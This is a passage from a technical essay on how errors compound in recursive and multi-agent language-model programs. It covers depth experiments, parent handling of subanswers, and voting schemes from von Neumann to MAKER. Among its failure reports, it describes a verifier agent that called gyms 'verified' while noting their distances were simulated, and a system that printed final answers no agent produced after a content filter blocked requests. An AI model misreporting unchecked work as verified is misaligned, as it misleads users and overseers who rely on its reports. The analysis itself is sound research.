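Of the eight changes, only the gain on BrowseComp+ and the loss on OOLONG exceed their margins. The gain is very unlikely to be chance. The loss is less certain, because it is one of the largest changes in a table with many possible comparisons, and a few large changes will appear by luck.

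Wang argues that the effects are large enough to trust without repeated runs, and cites DeepSeek's fall from 100% to 70% on S-NIAH. That fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is the difference between using no RLM and using one at depth 2. The results at depths 1 and 2 differ by three questions out of 20. If depth had no effect, two samples of 20 with the same total number of errors would still differ by at least three about 45% of the time.

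The two papers together cover twelve combinations of model and task. Moving from depth 1 to depth 2 raised the score in five, lowered it in six and left it unchanged in one.

Two papers found opposite effects of sub-calls on Qwen3-Coder's CodeQA score, which shows how unstable such results are. Zhang and colleagues found that the score fell from 66.0 to 56.0 when the model could make sub-calls, while *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) reports a rise from 53.8 to 59.8. The model scored 20 without the RLM in both papers, so most of the improvement came from letting it explore the input with code. The effect of sub-calls was too small for either test to establish whether they help or hurt.

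### Permitted depth and actual depth

The depth settings are limits that the models may not have reached. Cost is a rough way to check, because third-level calls add to it. Averaged over the four tasks, GPT-5 runs cost about $0.47 at depth 1, $0.53 at depth 2 and $0.39 at depth 3. Qwen3-Coder runs cost about $0.85, $1.39 and $1.31. Neither model cost more at depth 3 than at depth 2, which suggests that many runs made little use of the third level. This evidence is weak, because costs varied widely between runs and a third level that splits the same text into smaller pieces may not add much cost.

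In Wang's runs, DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds on an S-NIAH question without the RLM, 89 seconds at depth 1 and 345 seconds at depth 2. Its average token use fell from 25,200 at depth 1 to 20,100 at depth 2. Wang suspects that early crashes and loops of slow calls caused this pattern. Whatever the cause, a larger tree of calls with more chances of error doesn't obviously explain the lower score.

More recent agents also sometimes do not delegate when allowed to. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) let Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol start subagents on a task scored by income per hour of computing, but neither did. When the instructions required them to delegate at least five subtasks, Opus 5.5's income rose from $7.31 to $10.32, while GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from $9.70 to $2.09. A test that only permitted delegation would have shown no effect for either model.

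The opposite trends for GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder on OOLONG may reflect two further differences in set-up as well as differences between the models. GPT-5's sub-calls went to the smaller GPT-5-mini, whereas Qwen3-Coder called itself. At depth 2, GPT-5-mini gained a code environment, which may have helped this weaker model more than it would have helped GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues also gave only Qwen3-Coder a warning in its prompt against making too many sub-calls, because without it the model made thousands of calls on basic tasks.

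### Comparison with the independence model

If each parent has two children and the new root makes no errors, the independence model squares the success rate at each new level. The table compares these predictions with the observed scores, starting from depth 1.

| Model and task | Depth 1 | Depth 2, predicted | Depth 2, observed | Depth 3, predicted | Depth 3, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
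| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 48 | 23 | 26 | 5 | 32 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 56 | 31 | 56.5 | 10 | 58 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, S-NIAH | 85 | 72 | 70 | Not tested | Not tested |
| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | 42 | 18 | 34 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 60 | 36 | 55 | Not tested | Not tested |

At depth 2, the accuracy of Qwen3-Coder on OOLONG and DeepSeek on S-NIAH was close to what the formula predicts. But Qwen3-Coder then improved slightly at depth 3, where the formula predicts near-total failure. GPT-5 showed no decline.

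This version of the formula predicts too steep a decline for these experiments because it assumes that the task grows with the tree. Zhang and Wang kept the task the same size, so a further level could only divide the same input more finely. In the earlier example with 64 leaves, a second level lowered success from 52% to 48%. Samples of 20 or 50 are too small to detect such a decline. The data are therefore evidence against a rapid collapse with each permitted level, but they can't rule out a slow decline with each level that a program actually uses.

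The number of calls at depth 1 is better evidence on whether every call must be right. In OOLONG runs that ended correctly, Qwen3-Coder made about 500 sub-calls on average. If all 500 had to be right and errors were independent, a 50% chance of a correct answer would require an error rate of about 0.14% per call. A model is unlikely to be that accurate when sorting questions by meaning. Many OOLONG questions are only about which label is more common, so a few wrong labels often don't change the answer.

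Lumer, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, report a pattern that fits this. They tested GPT-5 on a broader set of OOLONG tasks, using a program where every child is a full agent with its own tools and the default depth limit is 3. This setup scored 89% on comparisons and 69% on questions that ask for a number. The scoring rule accounts for part of the gap, because a count off by one gets 75% of the credit and a count off by two gets 56%.

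### Trees that had to be deep

Older tests on GPT-3, a model from 2020, come closer to meeting the product formula's conditions. EleutherAI, an open research group, had the model evaluate functions built on one another. The function *f* was a simple sum, *g* combined two values of *f*, and *h* combined two values of *g*. GPT-3 listed the values it needed, answered each as a separate question, and then combined the results. The model couldn't skip a level, and almost any wrong value made the final number wrong.

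| Depth in EleutherAI's count | Split into subquestions | Answered directly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.0% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Squaring each score in the middle column predicts 4.8% at depth 2 and 0.3% at depth 3. The observed scores are slightly higher, perhaps because some functions used the same value twice and needed fewer distinct answers. Of the depth tests, this one matches the independence model most closely. In this test, depth was forced, the subanswers were essential, and the error rate was very high at every level.

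Accuracy also fell with depth when GPT-3 answered directly, because a deeper tree was a harder problem. Splitting the problem still gave better results than answering directly at every depth. So a recursive program's lower accuracy at greater depth doesn't show that it should have recursed less, since direct answers may have become less accurate too.

EleutherAI ran a second test in which GPT-3 simplified nested arithmetic expressions step by step in a single text. Accuracy fell from 66% to 39% and then 17% as the nesting increased. The share of wrong steps rose from 34% to 80%, and the share of badly formed answers rose from 4.5% to 46%, often because of unbalanced brackets. The steps became harder to write correctly, so assuming a constant error rate would have underestimated the decline.

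*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) tested taller trees on a task without exact answers. Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise short sections of a novel, then those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. The final summaries were generally sensible, but they matched the quality of human ones for only about 5% of the books. Longer books need taller trees, so this result can't separate the effect of height from that of length. It does show that a tree's output can lose quality and still be useful, because a summary can omit a minor character without being ruined the way a calculation is by a single wrong value.

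### Depth on newer models

No published study appears to have varied recursion depth for RLMs running on the leading models of late 2026. The nearest equivalent, *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), studies agents that delegate to subagents. It tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in August 2026, on writing research reports and on everyday tasks such as working with files. It varied the maximum depth from 1 to 3, counting levels below the root, and also limited the total number of agents, including the root.

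| Agents allowed | Reports: depth 1, 2, 3 | Everyday tasks: depth 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55.2, 54.9, 52.2 | 71.8, 66.4, 63.2 |
| 5 | 52.9, 52.1, 50.9 | 67.3, 58.3, 58.8 |
| 6 | 53.7, 48.9, 49.1 | 64.0, 60.2, 56.8 |

Depth 1 gave the best score in every row. This is stronger evidence than the RLM sweep because the limit on agents separates the effect of depth from that of the number of agents. Four agents can form a root with three children, or a chain in which each agent delegates to the next. Under the independence model, both arrangements have the same chance of success if all four agents must succeed and their error rates are the same. Under those assumptions, something else must have lowered the scores at greater depth, such as information lost between agents or extra work in coordinating them. On the everyday tasks with four agents, allowing a second level also made the agents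 read about 40% more text.

Yuan and colleagues give no error margins for the sweep. They had also already chosen four agents and depth 1 as their standard setting after pilot runs, so the rest of their system may suit that setting best. They explain the best number of agents by the structure of the tasks. The everyday tasks had an average of 2.8 links where the work could be split into independent parts, which leaves room for three or four agents and little reason for more.

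A small model trained to delegate gives the opposite result. In *Hermes*, Li, Goswami and colleagues (2026) let Qwen3-4B send work to fresh copies of itself while solving 238 competition mathematics problems, and averaged its accuracy over 16 attempts per problem. Before training, delegation cut accuracy from 37.1% to 16.2%. They then trained the root to delegate at depth 1, first on examples from stronger models and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers.

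| Training | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 39.9% | 40.8% |
| Examples and reinforcement learning | 47.3% | 55.6% |

After both stages, adding a second level of recursion raised accuracy by more than eight points, although the model had never trained with one. It also raised the number of possible calls from 7 to 43. The model often used the extra calls to retry the whole problem or check an earlier answer, so not every call had to succeed. If every call had been essential, the independence model would have predicted a large drop in accuracy.

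Other recent tests compare delegation with no delegation, and their results vary just as widely. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of AI search on questions with independent parts, delegation lowered accuracy more often than it raised it. *DAR* (2026), which tests reasoning about written rules, ran GPT-5.1 with and without an RLM limited to 50 sub-calls. With the RLM, accuracy fell from 86.3% to 12.5% on an airline task and from 69.2% to 11.4% on a task with numerical answers. On a version of the second task with only two possible answers, accuracy hardly changed, going from 70.0% to 68.3%.

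Zhang and colleagues show that such losses can depend on how the model splits a problem. They tested GPT-5.2 on long problems made of interdependent subproblems. As an RLM of depth 1, it did much better than the plain model on chess and logic, but its score fell from 26.0 to 5.6 on mathematics and from 40.4 to 11.0 on computer science. When they added hints to the prompt on how to break a problem down, the same model with the same maximum depth scored 32.0 on mathematics and 46.0 on computer science, both higher than without recursion.

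## What parents do with wrong, lost and conflicting subanswers

The hints that raised GPT-5.2's scores in mathematics and computer science changed how the root split a problem and what it did with the results. The model and the maximum depth stayed the same. According to a third view of recursion, such cases are typical, and the reliability of a tree depends more on how parents split questions and combine subanswers than on the number of calls.

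This view can't be right under the independence model, because every call counts equally. A tree with three children per parent has about twice as many leaves as parents, so leaf errors would cause most failures. The view becomes plausible once parents can stop errors from passing through. With a 1% error rate per call and a 50% pass-through rate, a tree of depth 5 fails at most 21% of the time. Halving the error rate of every call lowers that limit to about 10%, while halving the pass-through rate lowers it to about 3%.

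Zhang and colleagues based a training method on a similar idea. They reasoned that answering a sub-call is much like answering any other question, so a small model mainly needs to learn the root's job of handling the code environment and deciding when to make sub-calls. They trained Qwen3-8B on the root's turns from 1,000 runs by Qwen3-Coder, on tasks unrelated to the tests. Its scores as an RLM rose by a median of 28% across the four tasks of the depth sweep, and it ran more than three times as fast. The trained model probably answered its own sub-calls too, so better answers to them may explain part of the gain.

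### When the question goes wrong at the top

HCH is an idealised tree of people consulting copies of themselves. Its sceptics argue that if the person at the top fails to convey what they want to the level below, no one further down can correct the mistake, because only the person at the top knows what they meant. Extra copies can check an answer only against the question they received.

The same difficulty applies to judging the subanswers that come back. Someone who can't tell real expertise from a convincing imitation in a field probably can't tell which adviser to trust about it either, so delegating the judgement only shifts the problem to choosing an adviser.

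Defenders of HCH reply that the root doesn't have to split the question immediately. It can send the original wording to several teams that try different approaches, while other teams criticise and compare their work. Each call can also carry a pointer to its parent's context and ask about anything ambiguous.

Having three teams split the question separately guards well against a single bad split. If each team finds a valid split 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, at least one team finds a valid split 99% of the time. The root must still select the right answer, and copies of one model may all produce the same bad split. Using three teams helps less when the question itself is badly worded. Sceptics point out that any wording only approximates what the person wants, so teams given the same text share its flaws.

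This reflects a disagreement about why large organisations fail. Sceptics think the main obstacle is information. Problems rarely divide cleanly, and well-meaning people often solve the wrong problem because their instructions left too much open. Defenders put more weight on conflicting interests and the effort that checking takes. They argue that copies of one careful person would not have conflicting interests, and that HCH could spend nearly all its effort on checks. Sceptics answer that the person at the top would have to know which checks to ask for, and that nothing would show when the tree had overlooked a crucial question.

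One advantage of a self-calling program over an organisation is that it can copy the exact root question to every call. This gives some protection against a bad subquestion, but none if the user asked the wrong question.

Programs sometimes pass down the wrong question. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 10 of them, all among the 59 from a system called CaptainAgent, the manager gave its team a garbled description of the task or a different task, so the agents that produced the answer never received the real question. Checking at the end offered little protection, since in six of the 95 runs a verifier approved the work even though a corrupted handoff had caused the failure.

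### Bad splits with capable children

The clearest evidence that splits matter comes from LongCoT-mini, a benchmark of long, interdependent problems. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on it, both as a plain model and in an RLM with one level of calls below the root, each with and without hints.

| Subject | Plain model | Plain model with hints | RLM | RLM with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 37.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
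| Computer science | 40.4 | 32.0 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 27.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 19.1 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 30.0 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Overall | 38.7 | 28.6 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

Recursion raised the overall score by 12 points but severely lowered scores in two of the five subjects. The hints then raised the RLM's score by another 15 points but lowered the plain model's by 10. The hints describe a way of working that suits separate calls, and Zhang and colleagues report that the plain model often got confused when it tried to follow a similar plan in a single text. In mathematics, however, the plain model with hints beat the RLM with hints, so planning the work helped there and recursion added nothing.

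Under the hints, the root first asks a sub-call to list the subproblems, copy their wording exactly and note which ones depend on which. It then sends out every subproblem whose inputs are ready, together with the exact values it needs. Before using an answer, the root must get a second opinion or check that the answer is plausible, for example that it has the right sign and range. If the answer fails, the root sends the subproblem out again with an explanation of what was wrong. Finally, it assembles the final answer from stored values without recalculating anything.

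These instructions could raise all three factors in the product formula: the chance of a valid split, the accuracy of the children and the chance of a successful synthesis. The experiment therefore shows how much the parent's procedure matters, but not how much of the gain comes from the split alone.

Zhang and colleagues also forbid the root to solve subproblems with its own code, and they warn it that models which try this score close to zero. The RLM without hints may therefore have scored only 5.6 in mathematics because its root kept work that it should have delegated. If so, the low score has little to do with errors multiplying across calls.

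In a second experiment, on OOLONG, Zhang and colleagues put different example runs in GPT-5's prompt and classified its first attempt to split each task. Example runs improved both the first split and the final score, even when they were unrelated to the task. The model often recovered from a bad first split, but runs that started well did better overall. Task difficulty may explain part of this link, because an easy task is easier both to split and to answer. The effect of the example runs is better evidence that the first split matters, because the experimenters chose which examples to give.

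A parent may also split a question too early. *HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system whose planner waits for the results a subquestion depends on before dividing it further. In one search, the system had to find an author of a 1993 role-playing-game supplement who had also written a children's book in 2015. After a child returned the supplement's four authors, the planner created a subquestion to find which of the four had written such a book. When it had to plan everything in advance, it planned a separate search for children's authors with role-playing credits and a further step to reconcile the two lists.

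Both versions answered correctly, and the one that waited used one fewer leaf. Over 200 questions, accuracy was 92.0% with waiting and 90.5% without, a difference of three questions that could easily be chance. The median number of worker calls fell from 16 to 14 with waiting.

### Answers that the parent loses

A parent can receive everything it needs and still return the wrong result. In the OOLONG-Pairs run by Qwen3-Coder, for example, the model built an apparently good list and then wrote out a wrong answer instead. The input was a list of 787 quiz questions, each with a user number. The task was to list every pair of users in which both had asked at least one "abbreviation" or "description and abstract concept" question.

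The root began well. It looked at the format, then sent the questions to sub-calls in batches of 100 for labelling. Its code grouped the labels by user, found 131 users who qualified, and stored all 131 × 130 / 2 = 8,515 pairs of them in a variable.

The root tried to return this variable, but the attempt failed. It then checked the pairs, printed the first and last, and printed some statistics, none of which revealed a fault. It still started again with new sub-calls, and repeated the whole process five times. It wrote out its wrong answer only when the program required an answer.

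At about 15 characters per pair, the full list is more than 120,000 characters long, so the root could not realistically return it by writing it out. Each repetition gave the sub-calls another chance to label some questions differently, and the root had no rule for choosing between the resulting lists. More accurate leaf calls would not have fixed this run, but a rule to keep the first complete result unless a check finds a specific fault might have, as long as the program also accepted the variable as the answer.

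Zhang and colleagues suggest that the prompt didn't suit Qwen3-Coder and that the model had no training as an RLM. They often saw it verify answers repeatedly. A GPT-5 run on BrowseComp+ shows a more useful kind of check. The root had to name the winner of a beauty pageant at a town festival, and a sub-call found a likely winner in one of 1,000 documents. The root checked that document with two more calls. One confirmed the year, the festival's thirteenth anniversary and the winner's full name, and the other extracted the first and last names. The root then stopped and returned the right answer. This run cost about 8 cents, compared with $1.12 for the failed one.

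Sometimes the surrounding program replaces a lost answer with an invented one. Wang and colleagues searched the records of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which a main agent directs several specialists. In 26 runs, the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the main agent and ended the run. In 25 of those, the program then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. If a child in a recursive program failed this way, its parent would receive what looked like an ordinary subanswer.

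### When a parent can detect, locate and repair a fault

Suppose a parent is responsible for questions 1 to 400 of the earlier quiz list, of which 80 have a place as their answer and 320 do not. If one child counts the places and returns 83, the parent can detect the error only if it has overlapping information to compare the count with. It could get this by having two children count the places independently and a third count all the other questions, while code supplies the total of 400.

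| First count of places | Second count of places | Count of the rest | What the parent can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 80 | 320 | The first count is wrong, if only one child erred |
| 83 | 78 | 320 | At least two children erred, but it is unclear which |
| 83 | 83 | 320 | The third count seems wrong, though it is the only correct one |
| 95 | 95 | 305 | Nothing seems wrong, though all three counts are |

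In the first row, the parent can detect the fault, locate it and repair it by using 80, assuming only one child made a mistake. In the second row, every pair of subanswers conflicts. Two correct subanswers would fit together, so at most one of the three can be right. The parent can detect the fault but cannot locate it.

The third row contains a common-cause error. Both children that counted places included the same three questions about people, so the parent makes things worse if it takes the majority answer. In the last row, the parent had asked for questions "about places", and all three children included "Who founded Rome?" and 14 similar questions. Their subanswers agree perfectly because they shared the same faulty question.

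If the children returned question numbers as well as totals, three question numbers in the third row would appear both in the lists of places and in the list of the rest. The parent could then reread those three questions instead of guessing which child was right. The last row would still look consistent, and only a comparison with the root question could reveal the fault.

### What the parent can see

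Access to evidence does make a difference in experiments that change only the parent's information. Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, ran a model eight times on each question and then had the same model combine the results. The questions came from six benchmarks of web search and long research reports. The combining model received only the final answers, a summary of each run, or the final answers plus tools for searching the full records of the runs. The table gives the average scores.

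| Model | One run | Final answers only | Summaries | Searchable records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 30.0 | 42.6 | 41.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 40.2 | 52.8 | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 44.0 | 54.9 | 53.9 | 57.3 |

Searchable records gave every model its best average score, 2.4 to 5.3 points higher than using only the final answers. Searching them sometimes let the combining model build a correct answer from eight incorrect runs. It added about 6% to the cost of the eight runs, compared with about 4% for reading only the final answers and 41% for writing summaries.

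Isolation discards a child's working, which protects the parent from irrelevant text and old mistakes but also removes the evidence the parent needs to settle a conflict. A program can protect the parent and keep the evidence by storing the working outside the parent's context and letting the parent look things up. Most of the useful material seems to be what the children found, since hiding their private reasoning lowered the average by at most 2.8 points. However, all eight children attempted the same question, so the experiment doesn't show how much the records would help a parent whose children answer different parts.

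The parent often made mistakes even when the records were available. Lee and colleagues examined cases where at least one of MiniMax-M2.5's eight runs had the right answer but the combining model did not return it.

| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| The model retrieved the right evidence but misread or ignored it | 30 |
| It did not combine correct pieces into a complete answer | 9 |
| A plausible but wrong run misled it | 6 |
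| It did not retrieve the decisive evidence | 5 |

These totals combine four benchmarks. The paper lists 45 cases for one of them, DeepSearchQA, but its percentages and scores for that benchmark fit 26, which brings the total to 50. Two benchmarks supply nearly all the cases, so the exact shares may not apply elsewhere. Still, the parent had already retrieved the right evidence in 30 of the 50 cases, so better search tools would not have fixed those.

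Showing the parent only the point of disagreement can make evidence easier to judge. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, merge the steps on which several written solutions agree and let the solutions branch where they differ. At each branching point, a model called the auditor compares the next few steps of each branch and chooses the better-supported one.

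They tested this method with four systems of cooperating agents on four benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge. Its accuracy averaged 59.5%, compared with 56.3% for a majority vote. A model that judged the solutions without the tree scored 55.8%, so adding a judge was not enough by itself. When the majority was wrong but a minority was right, the auditor recovered the right answer in 65% of cases on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and in 82% on the harder AMC competition problems. The 82% fits 9 cases out of 11.

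Narrowing the comparison may not explain the whole gain. Yang and colleagues also trained the auditor on pairs of correct and incorrect branches so that it would rely less on how many agents supported each one. In some cases where conflicting answers remained at the end, the auditor could solve the problem from scratch, which amounts to an extra attempt. The models were also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and are now old.

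### How far errors travel

In the 95 failed runs, nobody settled the conflict. Claude, Anthropic's model, read the full record of each run and identified the earliest fault that led to the final failure. Wang and colleagues found that, in the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, this fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run. Another 67% of the run passed before the failure became visible. Across all 95 runs, the agents reused the wrong information at a median of five recorded points.

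In 68 runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 of them. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one case, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a fault in 29 runs, and agents responded to some problem in 34, usually by changing the plan or trying again. Only four responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. Agents typically changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it, so they repeated the same loop in another form.

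The study found no full repairs because it followed only faults that reached the end of 95 failed runs, which excluded any fault that agents had fully repaired. In 11 of the runs, people had labelled an earlier step as the decisive mistake, and in most of these the agents had fully repaired that mistake before a different fault caused the failure. The study therefore can't provide a repair rate. Its labels are also uncertain because no person checked a sample of Claude's annotations, although Claude's starting point for the fault was within one step of the human label in 59% of the runs that had one.

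Claude judged that restoring an agent's state to just before the fault would have been enough to repair 35 of the failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so a restart would have repeated it. The quiz example has the same problem, because the root's code stopped at question 1,000 and rerunning the leaves can't restore questions that the split left out.

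Most of these agents could read one another's messages, so they often had the contradicting evidence. In a tree of separate calls, the evidence may be in a child's context while the false belief is in the parent's. Isolation would then keep the false belief from spreading to some calls, but it could also keep the correction from reaching the parent.

### Letting a child return "unresolved"

A child that must return an answer will return one even when it has found nothing reliable. The program can instead let it return "unresolved", along with whatever it found. The RLM's standard prompt contains an example in which sub-calls should answer only if the evidence makes them confident.

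Marking unresolved subanswers can reduce the number of wrong answers a parent receives. Suppose a parent makes no errors itself and needs answers from all three of its children, each of which is right 90% of the time. Without marking, each child returns a wrong answer that looks right the other 10% of the time. With marking, it returns "unresolved" 8% of the time and a wrong answer 2% of the time. The parent returns "unresolved" if any child's result is still missing.

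| Arrangement | Right | Unresolved | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marking | 73% | 0% | 27% |
| Marking, no retry | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| Marking, one independent retry of unresolved children | 92% | 2% | 6% |

Marking alone turns most wrong answers into visible gaps but doesn't produce more right ones. A retry then fills most of those gaps if the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If the child failed because the subquestion couldn't be answered from its context, the retry will fail too, and the parent has to split the question differently.

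In a deep tree, a parent can't simply pass every gap upwards. The tree of depth 5 has 243 leaves, so if each is unresolved 8% of the time, almost every run has at least one gap. One retry lowers the share of unresolved leaves to 0.64%, but 79% of runs still have a gap. A parent must decide which gaps matter. A missing batch prevents an exact count, but it may not matter if the parent only has to compare the total with a threshold.

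Deng and colleagues' system marks each result to show whether its subquestion is resolved or still open. Calls that depend on an open result can go ahead with the partial findings, and the parent combines what it has. If the way the question was split can't lead to an answer, the planner may redo the split once, using a summary of the supported findings.

In one test, the system had to name the third song in a 24-song list that a music blog posted on 27 December. Its first search did not find the post. The planner kept the candidate albums and the posts it had already ruled out, then added a search based on the blog's weekly features. The system then found the list and correctly answered "Serial Killer" by Tobin Sprout. A version that could not change how it had split the question answered "Silent Night", a plausible but wrong guess for late December.

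The system rebuilt its split on 35 of 200 questions and answered 27 of them correctly. Without rebuilding, accuracy across all 200 fell from 92.0% to 89.5%, a difference of five questions, which is too few to rule out chance. The average number of worker calls also fell, from 23 to 19, so some of the benefit of rebuilding may come from the extra research. Deng and colleagues did not test the system without the marks, and the system never went more than two levels below the root.

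Marking also depends on whether a child can recognise its own failures, which varies with the task. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, the models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well on BrowseComp, where each question has one short answer. It was less reliable on academic questions and on questions with several answers. It had almost no relation to the quality of long medical answers and research reports.

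## Can voting and checking at each level hold errors down?

A program can put the same question to several copies of the model and take the majority answer, or test each answer with something other than the model. Either way, it does not have to rely on a single call to detect its own errors.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956), the mathematician John von Neumann studied circuits whose components sometimes give the wrong output. He asked whether such a circuit can stay reliable however long its chains of components become. His basic method is to build three copies of a circuit, give them the same input and take the majority output, though the component that takes the majority can also fail.

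The same method works for a tree of calls with yes-or-no answers. Suppose a parent puts one question to three independent children, each wrong with probability *x*. At least two of them are wrong with probability 3x² − 2x³. The parent then reports the majority answer, but reverses it by mistake with probability *e*. Its answer is wrong if it faithfully reports a wrong majority or reverses a right one, so its error rate is

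x′ = e + (1 − 2e)(3x² − 2x³)

Three such parents can vote on an answer for a parent above them, and so on up the tree. The table shows the error rate by number of levels.

| Parent error *e* | Leaf error | 1 level | 2 levels | 5 levels | 10 levels | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5.7% | 5.8% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 5% | 30% | 24% | 18% | 7.2% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 1/6 | 5% | 17% | 22% | 29% | 33% | 50% |
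| 20% | 5% | 20% | 26% | 36% | 42% | 50% |

When parents err at a rate *e* of 5%, the overall error rate settles near 6% and stays there however deep the recursion goes, even if the leaves are wrong 30% of the time. The settled level is ½(1 − √((1 − 6e)/(1 − 2e))), which is below 50% only if *e* is below 1/6. If *e* is 1/6 or higher, voting can't correct errors as fast as the parents add them, and the error rate approaches 50% as depth increases.

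With more voters, voting can tolerate a higher error rate in the parent calls. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) extends the calculation to any odd number of voters, and its formula gives a limit of 23% for five voters and 27% for seven. However, no number of voters can push the error rate below *e*, because the root can still reverse a correct result. If code counts the votes, *e* is close to zero.

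The parents in this tree only vote, so the root answers a question that any leaf could have attempted. In a more useful tree, each parent also combines answers to different subquestions. Von Neumann analysed this case with components that take three different inputs, each the result of a three-way vote. Such a component can be wrong if it fails or if any of its inputs is wrong. The construction controls errors only if each component fails less than 0.73% of the time, and a final error rate of 2% requires a component failure rate of about 0.41%.

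The tree with three subquestions per parent and a 1% error rate per call would exceed that limit, but the limit assumes that the voting components fail as often as the others. If code does the voting, the same reasoning allows an error rate of up to about 2.9% per call. At a 1% error rate, the root is then wrong at most about 1.1% of the time at any depth. Without voting, the root of the depth-5 tree is wrong 97% of the time.

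Better arrangements can't remove such limits altogether. For tree-shaped circuits whose components combine two yes-or-no inputs, *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) gives an exact limit of (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9%. If components fail more often than that, there are functions that no such circuit can compute reliably. The limit does not apply directly to language models, because a call can return evidence along with a yes-or-no answer.

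### What the copies cost

The votes at every level are independent only if a parent sends each of its three subquestions to three children and each child builds its own subtree. A tree of depth 5 then has 59,049 leaves instead of 243, and 66,430 calls instead of 364. At depth *d*, the number of leaves is 3<sup>d</sup> times larger. Von Neumann found the same growth in circuits and called the procedure impractical.

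Tripling each call takes far fewer calls than tripling each subtree. The program runs every call three times on the same input and passes only the majority answer upwards. This triples the total number of calls whatever the tree's depth, so the tree of depth 5 needs 1,092. If calls err independently 1% of the time and code counts the votes, each majority answer is wrong 0.03% of the time, and the whole tree succeeds 90% of the time. With five runs per call, it succeeds 99.6% of the time.

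The method that needs less computation also protects less against errors. An error that survives its vote is passed to all three copies of the next call, so a later vote is unlikely to correct it. The risk of failure therefore still grows with the number of calls, though far more slowly than without voting, and larger trees need more copies per vote. The program must also vote on how to split each question, which is awkward when three copies split it in three different but valid ways.

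Von Neumann's alternative, called multiplexing, carries every signal on a bundle of many lines. After each operation, the circuit shuffles the lines to spread out errors from a common source, then takes majority votes among small groups of lines. The number of copies stays the same from stage to stage instead of tripling.

### Votes on open-ended answers

Alignment researchers who wanted to train models on trees like HCH faced the same problem, because each round of combining fallible decisions makes errors more common. Reliability amplification is the task of turning an agent that usually works into one that works more often. In one proposal, three copies of the agent discuss a decision and each suggests an action. Each copy then votes for every suggestion it approves of, and the program picks at random among those with the most votes.

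Such votes could remove errors faster than combining decisions adds them. If each of three copies fails with probability ε, at least two fail with probability about 3ε². Combining ten decisions raises the error rate to about 10ε, and an ideal vote among three copies of the result lowers it to about 3(10ε)², or 300ε². One round of combining and voting therefore reduces the error rate if ε is below about 1/300. An error rate of 0.1% falls to about 0.03%, while an error rate of 1% rises to nearly 3%.

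This calculation assumes that two sound copies can outvote a faulty one, which is easy when there is only one right answer. An open-ended question might have 99 good answers and one bad one. If each copy picks an answer at random and can't recognise good answers from the others, voting leaves the error rate at 1%. If the copies recognise good answers slightly more often than chance, voting can lower the error rate slightly, and repeated votes may lower it further.

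Voting on a series of decisions is harder still. Three copies may each begin a sensible plan that the other two can't finish. If the program chooses one plan and the copy that produced it fails, the others can't take over unless all three had first adopted a shared version. The copies must also be about equally capable, since a faulty copy that produces more persuasive arguments than the others could win the vote.

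### A million steps without an error

MAKER, the system described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, avoids these difficulties by making each question so small that correct answers match exactly. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With three pegs and 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2<sup>20</sup> − 1, or 1,048,575, moves.

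MAKER uses a chain of fresh calls instead of a tree. Each call receives the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. The program repeats the call until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. It discards answers that exceed 750 tokens or break the required format, which includes listing every disk exactly once. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that such answers often come from confused reasoning. The error rate was around 0.1% for short answers but about 10% for those longer than 700 tokens.

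The worst case for this vote is that all wrong calls give the same wrong answer. If a call is right with probability *p*, the vote then selects the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)<sup>k</sup>)

The table applies this to the whole puzzle, assuming that each call is right 99% of the time and that errors are independent.

| Lead required (*k*) | Wrong decisions per step | Success over all steps | Calls needed |
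|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | 0% | 1.0 million |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 0% | 2.1 million |
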